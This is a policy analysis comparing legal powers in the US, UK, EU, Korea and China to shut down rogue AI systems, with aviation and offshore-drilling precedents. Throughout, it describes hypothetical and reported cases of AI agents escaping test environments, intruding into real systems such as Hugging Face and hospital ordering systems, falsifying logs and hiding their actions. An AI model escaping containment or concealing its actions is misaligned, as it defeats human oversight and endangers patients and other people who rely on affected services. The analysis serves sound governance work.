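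On Sunday at eight the developer telephones CISA, although the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. That deadline is reasonable for a written report but far too slow for an emergency warning. The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof. At noon the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred.

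A proportionate order would suspend the vendor's account without affecting the developer's other customers. The Secretary could order any action that companies must be able to perform. The bill's list of those actions omits throttling but is not exhaustive, and the sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to order a slowdown as well as a shutdown.

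The developer closes the account. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system ran), notify the operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. Preserving the evidence matters here because the agents have already falsified one log. But the order binds only the developer, so the vendor's program still has access to the wholesaler's website and could continue running on another company's model.

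If the developer disputes the order, it has until noon on Tuesday to petition the Secretary, who then has five days to decide. Silence counts as a refusal, and the petition does not suspend the order. The developer also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The court could presumably pause the order during its review, since the bill rules out an automatic pause only for the petition to the Secretary. This is a clearer route than Anthropic had in June, when export law barred most review of the evidence. But the bill offers it only to the company that receives the order, so the vendor and the hospitals would need other grounds to sue.

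A developer that defies the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in over $20 million a day, so the largest developers could afford the fines for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel developers to comply.

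One exception could weaken the duty to have a working switch. A technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The exception applies to the whole section of law the bill would create, including emergency orders. Read literally, it would spare a developer from any fine if its shutdown mechanism failed when needed but was repaired within that period.

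The bill sets no test for turning the system back on, and an order has no expiry date. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the action taken, but the bill sets no deadline. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in June, when it had no public list of conditions to meet.

### Why an escape from a test may fall outside the bill

Now suppose the developer is testing an unreleased successor in an isolated environment. Its agents escape, reach the hospitals' real ordering systems and cancel the same orders. The danger to patients is just as great, but the Secretary may have no power to act.

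A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment. This is the more sensible reading. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the developer could reply that the agents were still carrying out the task set by the test. A company facing a shutdown would have a strong incentive to make that argument in court.

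The bill also might not cover unreleased models. It applies only to a company that offers "such technology" to third parties and earns $500 million from it. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so if "such technology" means the particular model, the developer is not covered for it, however much its older models earn. The older models would bring the company within the bill if the phrase means any AI system above the $100 million threshold. The text fits the narrower reading at least as well.

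The testing exclusion leaves an awkward gap, because the intrusion that prompted the bill began in a test. The sponsors introduced the bill in response to OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was unreleased, so a court could find the developer covered for one and not for the other. The Secretary's annual rules could settle the question of coverage, but they could not change the definition of a covered incident. Congress would have to amend the testing exclusion, perhaps by limiting it to events that stay inside the test environment.

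At least ten more members, nine of them Democrats, signed on to H.R. 9917 between July and 5 October, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk (2026). The tracker records no roll-call vote on the bill.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

A British minister would find it hard to enforce an order against a developer in California, but many of the machines that run AI are in Britain. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel telling the Commons on 16 June that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market. The bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to larger data centres.

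UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text of Sobel's new clause and lists eleven co-sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre makes available.

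Under NC12, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of a relevant computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American bill, NC12 would allow a shutdown before the worst harm had occurred, but only once a network had been compromised. It would also cover people who use AI as a weapon, because the system need not have acted autonomously.

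Data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, maintain secure channels to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are an advantage over the American bill, which requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to practise using it. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, giving reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House.

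Officials could close an operator's premises or switch off its systems themselves if they believed that it had broken the rules or might be about to. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation, but NC12 gives no such right against the original direction. An operator that obeyed a mistaken direction at once could presumably seek ordinary judicial review, but the clause would not offer it compensation. Oddly, this would leave it worse off than an operator that resisted until officials arrived.

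The campaign group ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the clause, emphasizes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. That definition appears only in a list of topics for the minister's six-monthly reports, so the shutdown power does not depend on it. The definition of "used or deployed" matters more. It covers an AI system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, have access to it. An unreleased model that escaped from a test would probably fall outside NC12 too.

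The Commons voted on three amendments on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that one of them, requiring a strategy on digital sovereignty, lost by 77 votes to 255. NC12 did not become part of the bill. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tried again in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and, where they threatened national security, data centres. He argued that the government had no clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown.

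The British government rejected the idea of a national kill switch on 11 September. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not stop people developing or misusing models elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch for protection from AI in general, but it is weaker when the agent to be shut down is running on servers in Britain.

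### The powers the British government preferred

The British government rejected a kill switch while asking Parliament for powers that could serve part of the same purpose. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes the government's proposal for "vendor-related directions". The Secretary of State could order an organisation that provides an essential service to restrict, disable or stop using a product that could create a risk to national security, wherever in the world its supplier is.

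Parliament would normally have to approve the regulations that specify which organisations can receive such directions. In an urgent case, ministers could make the regulations without prior approval, but they would lapse after 28 days (not counting recesses) unless both Houses approved them. A direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. On national security grounds, the minister could withhold the reasons for a direction and require its recipient to keep it secret.

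If ministers had specified the 300 hospitals in regulations, they could order all of them to disconnect the agent, even if its model ran in Virginia. That would protect the patients, but the model would keep running and the agent's other customers would remain exposed. It would also be slower than using an off switch, because a direction must allow a reasonable time for any action it requires.

The government went further on 19 October, tabling an amendment to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections could give officials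 the evidence they need to make an emergency decision. By late October, though, the government had not accepted the last-resort power that Sobel and Clement-Jones had asked for.

### Orders to developers compared with orders to data centres

The American bill and the British clause, NC12, fail in different situations. The cases below assume that the developer is large enough for the American bill to apply and the danger is grave enough for NC12 to apply.

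| Case | H.R. 9917 (order to the developer) | NC12 (order to the data centre) |
|---|---|---|
| A widely sold model, running near London, pursues a goal of its own and disrupts British hospitals | Yes | Yes |
| The same model does this from servers in Virginia | Yes | No, because there is no British building to close |
| Criminals use a widely sold model, running near London, to break into the power grid's network | Probably not until deaths or damage reach the threshold | Yes |
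| Criminals run their own copy of a downloadable model in a British data centre | No, because the developer cannot stop the copy | Doubtful, because they do not offer the copy to others |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test near London | Doubtful | Probably not, because too few people have access to the model |

Where both powers apply, an order to the developer will usually do less damage than an order to the data centre operator. The developer can suspend one customer, withdraw one capability or restore an earlier version. The operator may simply rent out space and electricity, without knowing which machines run the model. If it cuts the power, it may also take down other customers' systems, such as a bank's payments or a hospital's patient records. NC12 lets the minister target an AI system instead of the whole building, but the operator could carry out that order only if it could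 find the system.

Closing a data centre may also fail to stop the service, because large providers often spread their work across several sites to survive the loss of one. The data centre is still a valuable second target when the developer is abroad, refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its systems. A country with both powers could first order the developer to act, then close the data centre if that failed.

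### Services that depend on the system

A shutdown order interrupts the work of people who did nothing wrong, and the disruption could be large. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the American bill has raised concerns about business continuity. If each of the 300 hospitals places 200 orders a day through its agent, suspending the vendor's account would leave pharmacists to place 60,000 orders a day themselves. Some hospitals may no longer have enough staff who know how to do this.

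A backup supplier helps only if it uses a different model. A hospital might keep a second ordering system from another vendor, then discover during a shutdown that both systems run on the same developer's model. Customers of a popular model would all lose it at the same time and compete for the same temporary staff and alternative systems.

H.R. 9917 mostly addresses the harm a shutdown could cause in its provisions on rulemaking, when it should do so in those on emergency orders. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup. The bill does not repeat either requirement for an emergency order, which must be proportionate to the incident. A Secretary could reasonably read proportionality as including the harm from the shutdown, but the bill should make this explicit.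 Customers would hear about an order only after the Secretary had issued it, and the bill provides no compensation if the shutdown turns out to be a mistake.

Supporters can fairly reply that a dangerous system may interrupt the same services for longer. The bill could also reduce disruption, because a company that has built and tested a way to suspend one account has less need to switch off everyone's access, as Anthropic did in June. That benefit depends on the Secretary requiring such controls in advance. Hospitals would also need their own drills, which neither proposal requires.

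### Giving the decision to one member of the government

The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security at will. A president who disliked a developer could press for an order against it, citing a minor act of concealment by its model even though competitors' models had done similar things. The other two officials could object but not block the order. The bill also exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might be unable to check whether the Secretary had treated developers alike. The accusations of favouritism in June make this a serious weakness.

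Lieu says the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Without such a statute, officials may still act, as they did in June, but under a law poorly suited to the purpose. H.R. 9917 would require a finding that a defined event had occurred, a report to Congress and an opportunity for a court to review the shutdown order. These requirements would improve on the export-control order, but they would be stronger with a deadline for the report, an expiry date for the shutdown order and a minimum level of harm for every trigger.

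Homeland Security also may not be the right department. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, knows how to handle attacks on networks, but the government's main testers of advanced models work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Consulting the Commerce Secretary would let them advise on the decision, provided they were asked in time.

Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the British department that introduced the cybersecurity bill no longer exists and that another department is now responsible for the bill. British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so the powers survive such changes. A data centre operator would still need to know in advance who could order a shutdown. Clement-Jones and another peer, Lord Tarassenko, proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced models. This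 would give technical experts more of the work, but someone would still need the authority to make urgent decisions.

A kill switch also gives attackers a new target. In the Commons debate where Sobel proposed one, the chair of Parliament's national security committee warned about hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark. Their buyers had discovered that the buses contained kill switches, which could have disabled whole transport networks. An attacker who could imitate the minister's order, or take over a developer's shutdown controls, could do similar damage to every service that depends on a model. NC12 requires secure communication channels, which would address part of this risk. H.R. 9917 provides for voluntary standards on shutting systems down but does not expressly require companies to secure the switch.

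Critics can also argue that a legally required switch would give customers and politicians false confidence. A developer could meet every requirement in H.R. 9917 and still be unable to recall a stolen copy of its model or cancel instructions its agents had already sent. Officials might then approve riskier uses, believing they could always stop them. This is a good reason not to treat compliance as proof of safety, but it is a weak argument against having a switch. Without one, a company would still be unable to recall stolen copies or cancel sent instructions, and it would also be unable to stop its own model.

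### People who could not start a shutdown

Under either proposal, the pharmacist who first noticed the cancelled insulin orders could call an official, but the official would have no duty to decide anything. An engineer at the developer who discovers that a model has been hiding its actions would be in the same position. H.R. 9917 requires the company to report the incident but gives the engineer no protected way to report it herself if her managers refuse. European law gives some outsiders a formal right to complain or raise an alert, which neither proposal offers.

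Rival companies have no standing either. Keeping the decision away from them makes sense, since an unwarranted shutdown could bring them their competitor's customers, but they may have the best evidence. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion a week before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Under H.R. 9917, a company in that position could ask the Secretary to act but could not require a decision. The bill's review procedure lets a developer contest an unwarranted shutdown order, but no one can use it to challenge a failure to issue a warranted one.

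## Shutdown powers in European Union, Korean and Chinese law

If the hospital were in Ghent, the pharmacist would have a legal right to complain to a public authority about the agent. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state, gives that right to anyone who suspects a breach. It also lets a panel of scientists send a formal warning about a model to the European Commission. The Commission is the EU's executive and supervises the largest models through its AI Office. Neither the complainants nor the panel can order that a system be stopped. The Act leaves that, in different forms, to the organisation using the system, to national authorities and to the Commission.

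| Who | What they may or must do | On what grounds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Complain to a national authority (Article 85) | Grounds to think someone has breached the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| A downstream provider (a business that builds another company's model into its own system) | Complain to the AI Office about the model's provider (Article 89) | A reasoned claim that the provider has breached the Act | 2 August 2026 |
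| The scientific panel | Send the AI Office a "qualified alert" (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | 2 August 2026 |
| The deployer's human overseer | Interrupt a high-risk system (Article 14) | None stated | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| The deployer | Suspend its own use of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
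| A national authority | Require correction, withdrawal or recall of a system, and impose it if the operator fails to act (Article 79) | A finding that a risky system breaches the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| The Commission | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. All the provisions in the table are binding law, but the Act does not yet require anyone to build a stop button or suspend a dangerous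 system.

### Where a complaint goes

Article 85 requires the authority to take a complaint into account in its supervision, but it sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the authority to stop anything in the meantime.

The pharmacist would also have to work out where to send her complaint. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Because the vendor built its agent on another company's model, a complaint about the agent would go to a Belgian authority and one about the model to the AI Office. She has no way of knowing on a Saturday night whether the agent or the model is at fault.

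Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for downstream providers and a whistleblower tool. An engineer who finds that her employer's model has been hiding its actions can therefore report it to the AI Office, while the American bill provides no such channel.

### Who may press the stop button

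An agent that only orders stock may not count as high risk, in which case Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it. If it also calculated patients' insulin doses, it would probably be a medical device and a high-risk system. This example assumes that the agent does both and that the year is 2029.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The hospital chooses those people, so the pharmacist may stop the agent herself only if the hospital has assigned her. If it has assigned only the duty manager, she has to find him. Perez emphasizes that no public authority has power over the button.

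The Act does not define "safe state". For an agent that calculates doses, the safe state might be to keep each patient on their last dose, or to hand every decision to a nurse. The vendor has to choose when it designs the system, and if it chooses wrongly, pressing the stop button could be as dangerous as the fault.

Article 14 also does not specify how much evidence the overseer needs before intervening. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty, describes her as deciding "if, when and how to intervene". The hospital's duty under Article 26 is clearer. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. Ten unexplained changes to insulin doses would surely be reason enough. However, the duty as worded covers only use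 "in accordance with the instructions", so a hospital that had misconfigured the agent might argue that it did not apply.

Under the Act, a hospital can be fined for failing to suspend a dangerous system, while any liability for suspending a safe one comes from its contract and national law. The Act does not say whether the employee who suspends a safe system is protected. The EU has also shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The threat of a fine should push cautious hospitals towards suspending systems, but an overseer who fears her employer or the vendor may still hesitate.

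### How long an official stop would take

If the hospital did nothing, the Belgian authority would have to act, in four steps:

1. It evaluates the agent. Article 79 sets no time limit for this.
2. It hears the vendor. The EU's general rules on market surveillance normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond, but an authority may skip this step in an urgent case.
3. It requires the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within a period that it chooses, up to a maximum of 15 working days.
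4. If the vendor fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, withdraw or recall the agent.

A two-week evaluation followed by the full periods in steps two and three would take seven weeks. An authority that already had good evidence, skipped the hearing and gave the vendor 24 hours could finish in two or three days. The law allows an authority to act this quickly but never requires it to. On the first night, only the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer could act in time.

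The EU AI Act defines a recall to include taking a system out of service or "disabling the use" of it, so a recall can reach an agent that is already running. Under Article 82, a national authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. In that case the Commission can only decide whether the national measure is justified and propose others, whereas if it finds a measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must take restrictive measures too.

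The Omnibus has weakened these powers for now. Article 79 depends on a breach, which a national authority will have trouble finding until the main requirements for high-risk systems apply.

### From an alert to the withdrawal of a model

If the model itself is at fault, the vendor can complain to the AI Office as a downstream provider. According to Mondaq, a complaint does not establish liability or impose a sanction, but a well-supported one can give the office grounds to open an inquiry.

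A more prominent route is the qualified alert, which the scientific panel can send if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. Under the implementing rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The stated reason is the possible consequences for the company. A majority would be a sensible condition for withdrawing a model, but an alert only invites the Commission to look into the matter. A late alert could do much more harm than a mistaken one, which would mean some paperwork for the company. In an emergency, a single member would do better to telephone the AI Office than to wait for a vote.

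Under *Article 90*, the European Commission may then use its powers to assess the risk, after informing the board of member-state representatives. It can demand information, evaluate the model itself and request measures from the provider, the strongest of which is to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word used in Article 93 is "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

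None of these steps has a fixed deadline. Article 93 also applies only to the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running for customers elsewhere. It is less clear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act's definition of recall covers AI systems and does not mention models.

Providers have promised to act sooner under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether its model's risks are unacceptable. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) list two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days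 for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq. One set went to leading developers and covered security, external testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

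In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed to a further round of questions, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The questions covered every instance of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes these questions but does not mention a qualified alert.

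Some outlets had reported in October that the Commission was investigating the two companies. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, was more cautious, telling reporters that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations is "also possible" (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). By the end of November the Commission had not announced any request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

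The Commission therefore sent the two companies detailed questions about the incidents 96 days after its powers began. OpenAI had contained the agents long before then, so the delay shows how fast the Commission investigates rather than how fast it could act in an emergency. The Commission's lack of information is more worrying. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

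Officials cannot responsibly order a withdrawal without the facts, however broad their powers. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few. The Office also depends on foreign companies and governments for access. EU officials could not test Mythos until months after the US export order in June.

### Models that escape during testing

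The incidents also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers models still being tested. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official gave the Hugging Face intrusion as an example.

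The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better than its wording. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which supports the Commission's reading, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned the escape. Of the two models involved, OpenAI had released only GPT-5.6 Sol, a few days earlier, so the Commission's position is much stronger on that model than on the unreleased one.

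Even if a court accepted the Commission's reading, Article 93 would be an awkward remedy, because a company cannot withdraw a model it has never put on the market. The Commission would need to order the company to end the test or cut off the agents' access, and the Act contains no express power to do either. The problem is likely to recur. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google also said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

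### Korea's emergency shutdown request

South Korea has had a more direct power since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The request can go to any company that develops, uses or provides the technology, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

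This design suits the hospital's emergency much better than the EU procedure does. The health minister could write to the hospital, the vendor and the developer on the same night. She would not need to find that anyone had broken the law. Nor would she have to wait for an incident, as the American Secretary of Homeland Security would under H.R. 9917.

The weakness is that the science minister may specify the technical measures needed for an emergency shutdown but can only recommend that companies adopt them. An agency could therefore demand a shutdown from a company that had never built the means to carry one out, and the company might cite this as good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organisation behind it, could work in a real emergency. Each agency might wait for another to act, but a ministry that understands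 hospitals, for example, can act without first persuading a technology regulator. Designating an agency for each sector and holding regular exercises would keep that advantage and remove most of the confusion.

The provision also excludes purely financial harm. An agent emptying bank accounts would not meet the test unless it also endangered someone's life or body.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not strengthen this power. It requires companies to manage risks and respond to safety accidents. If an investigation finds a breach, the science minister may order the company to stop or correct it. The order is binding, and a company that disobeys can be fined, but the procedure is too slow for an emergency. The law refers to the older emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

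### China's emergency system

China's binding rules for stopping AI services mainly target unlawful content. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

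Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, took effect in July 2026 and come closer to an emergency power. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop offering it, and keep the relevant records. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators must order it to stop. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan even when people are harmed, so for a large company the order to stop is the more serious penalty. These rules would not cover the hospital's ordering agent, because it does not imitate a human companion.

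China also has a general system for managing disasters. According to Zhang and colleagues, its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. They note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China could therefore respond to an AI emergency through an organisation that already has established responsibilities and experience of mobilising resources quickly. The EU and Korea have not built such an organisation for AI.

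The documents that adapt this system to AI are mostly not binding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services. They define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out responses for each of the four phases. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also non-binding, lists the loss of human control as a risk. A non-mandatory national standard of April 2025 recommends mechanisms for responding rapidly to emergencies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a voluntary framework under which a model's development or release can be restricted if it crosses certain "red lines".

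Zhang and colleagues propose that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures that would apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These requirements would improve prevention and early warning, but someone would still need explicit authority to halt a model that had already escaped control. Perez finds no provision granting that authority in the Chinese AI rules he examined.

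### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez looked for stop requirements in forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding ones in seven. These are the AI Act, the two Korean and two Chinese instruments described above, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, which has little to do with emergencies.

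These requirements are probably less rare than seven out of forty suggests. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with much the same problem, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. About a dozen of the others are standards, company policies and voluntary declarations, which cannot contain a binding requirement. The content of the seven is better evidence than their number for Perez's view that the law of stopping is thin. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean laws provide for halting a running system, and none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

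Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while those who use it must record and report what happened. A government agency can also require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Under this law, the pharmacist's hospital would have to report the cancelled orders, and the official who received the report would have the power to act on it.

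## How regulators ground aircraft and halt drilling, and how courts review them

Officials still have little experience using the shutdown powers in AI law, but regulators in older industries have halted dangerous technology many times. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country on preliminary evidence, and the order stood for 20 months. In May 2010 the Department of the Interior stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well. A court blocked that order within four weeks. Both orders were broad, but the FAA's reasons supported that breadth much better than Interior's did.

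### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. China grounded the model the next day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) took effect on the evening of 12 March, before investigators had established the exact causes. Perez notes that the FAA, which acted on 13 March, was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so.

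The American order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites a statute on air safety emergencies. If the head of the agency determines that such an emergency exists and requires immediate action, he may issue an order that takes effect at once. He does not need a judge's permission or proof that Boeing broke a rule. By contrast, a European authority acting against an AI system normally has to find a breach.

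The FAA had thin evidence when it ordered the grounding. That day, investigators obtained new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off. Together with better satellite data on its flight path, this indicated "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause. The FAA did not claim to know the cause. But the evidence concerned the design that all the grounded aircraft shared, and the crashes had killed 346 people.

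The FAA could arguably have acted sooner. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) describes the order as a retreat from the agency's earlier strategy of reaffirming that the aircraft was safe. The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the three days before the order. According to the aviation reporter David Shepardson, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis on 12 March that put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. The broadcaster KTVZ reports that the agency never completed the analysis and that managers did not review it. Officials said they were waiting for more detailed data. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March but found it hard to interpret. China grounded the aircraft that day.

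The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding aircraft, according to HSToday. A regulator can evidently hold a strong emergency power for years without a clear procedure for using it.

It is also uncertain how far the FAA made this decision alone. President Trump announced the grounding himself (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). Boeing said it had recommended a suspension the same day "out of an abundance of caution", according to Business Jet Traveler. But the acting head of the FAA signed an order with written findings about the two crashes, which airlines and courts could examine whatever else had influenced the decision.

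The FAA let any MAX already in the air complete its "soonest planned landing" but not take off again. Airlines could apply for permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and the FAA could issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, by contrast, shut out foreign employees who might have helped to repair the safeguards.

An airline that defied the grounding risked losing the certificate it needs to operate. American AI developers need no such certificate, so a regulator has less to take away from them. Anyone with a "substantial interest" in the FAA's order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

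The order had no end date. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, after requiring a repair to the software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to complete the corrective action before further flight, train their pilots on the changes and carry out maintenance. The FAA would restrict a foreign-registered MAX if its home regulator did not require the new design or an alternative at least as safe.

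Perez observes that the aircraft's return did not depend on a date or on the end of the accident investigations. This was sensible, because a design fault remains until someone fixes it, and engineers may fix it before investigators finish assigning blame.

### Why a court blocked the drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The suspension halted work on 33 rigs and froze new permits but did not affect wells already producing oil.

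The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act clearly authorized Salazar to suspend drilling that posed a threat of "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. His order had a time limit, unlike the FAA's later order.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined the suit. Businesses in a similar position, such as the vendor and the hospitals, could not use the review procedure in H.R. 9917.

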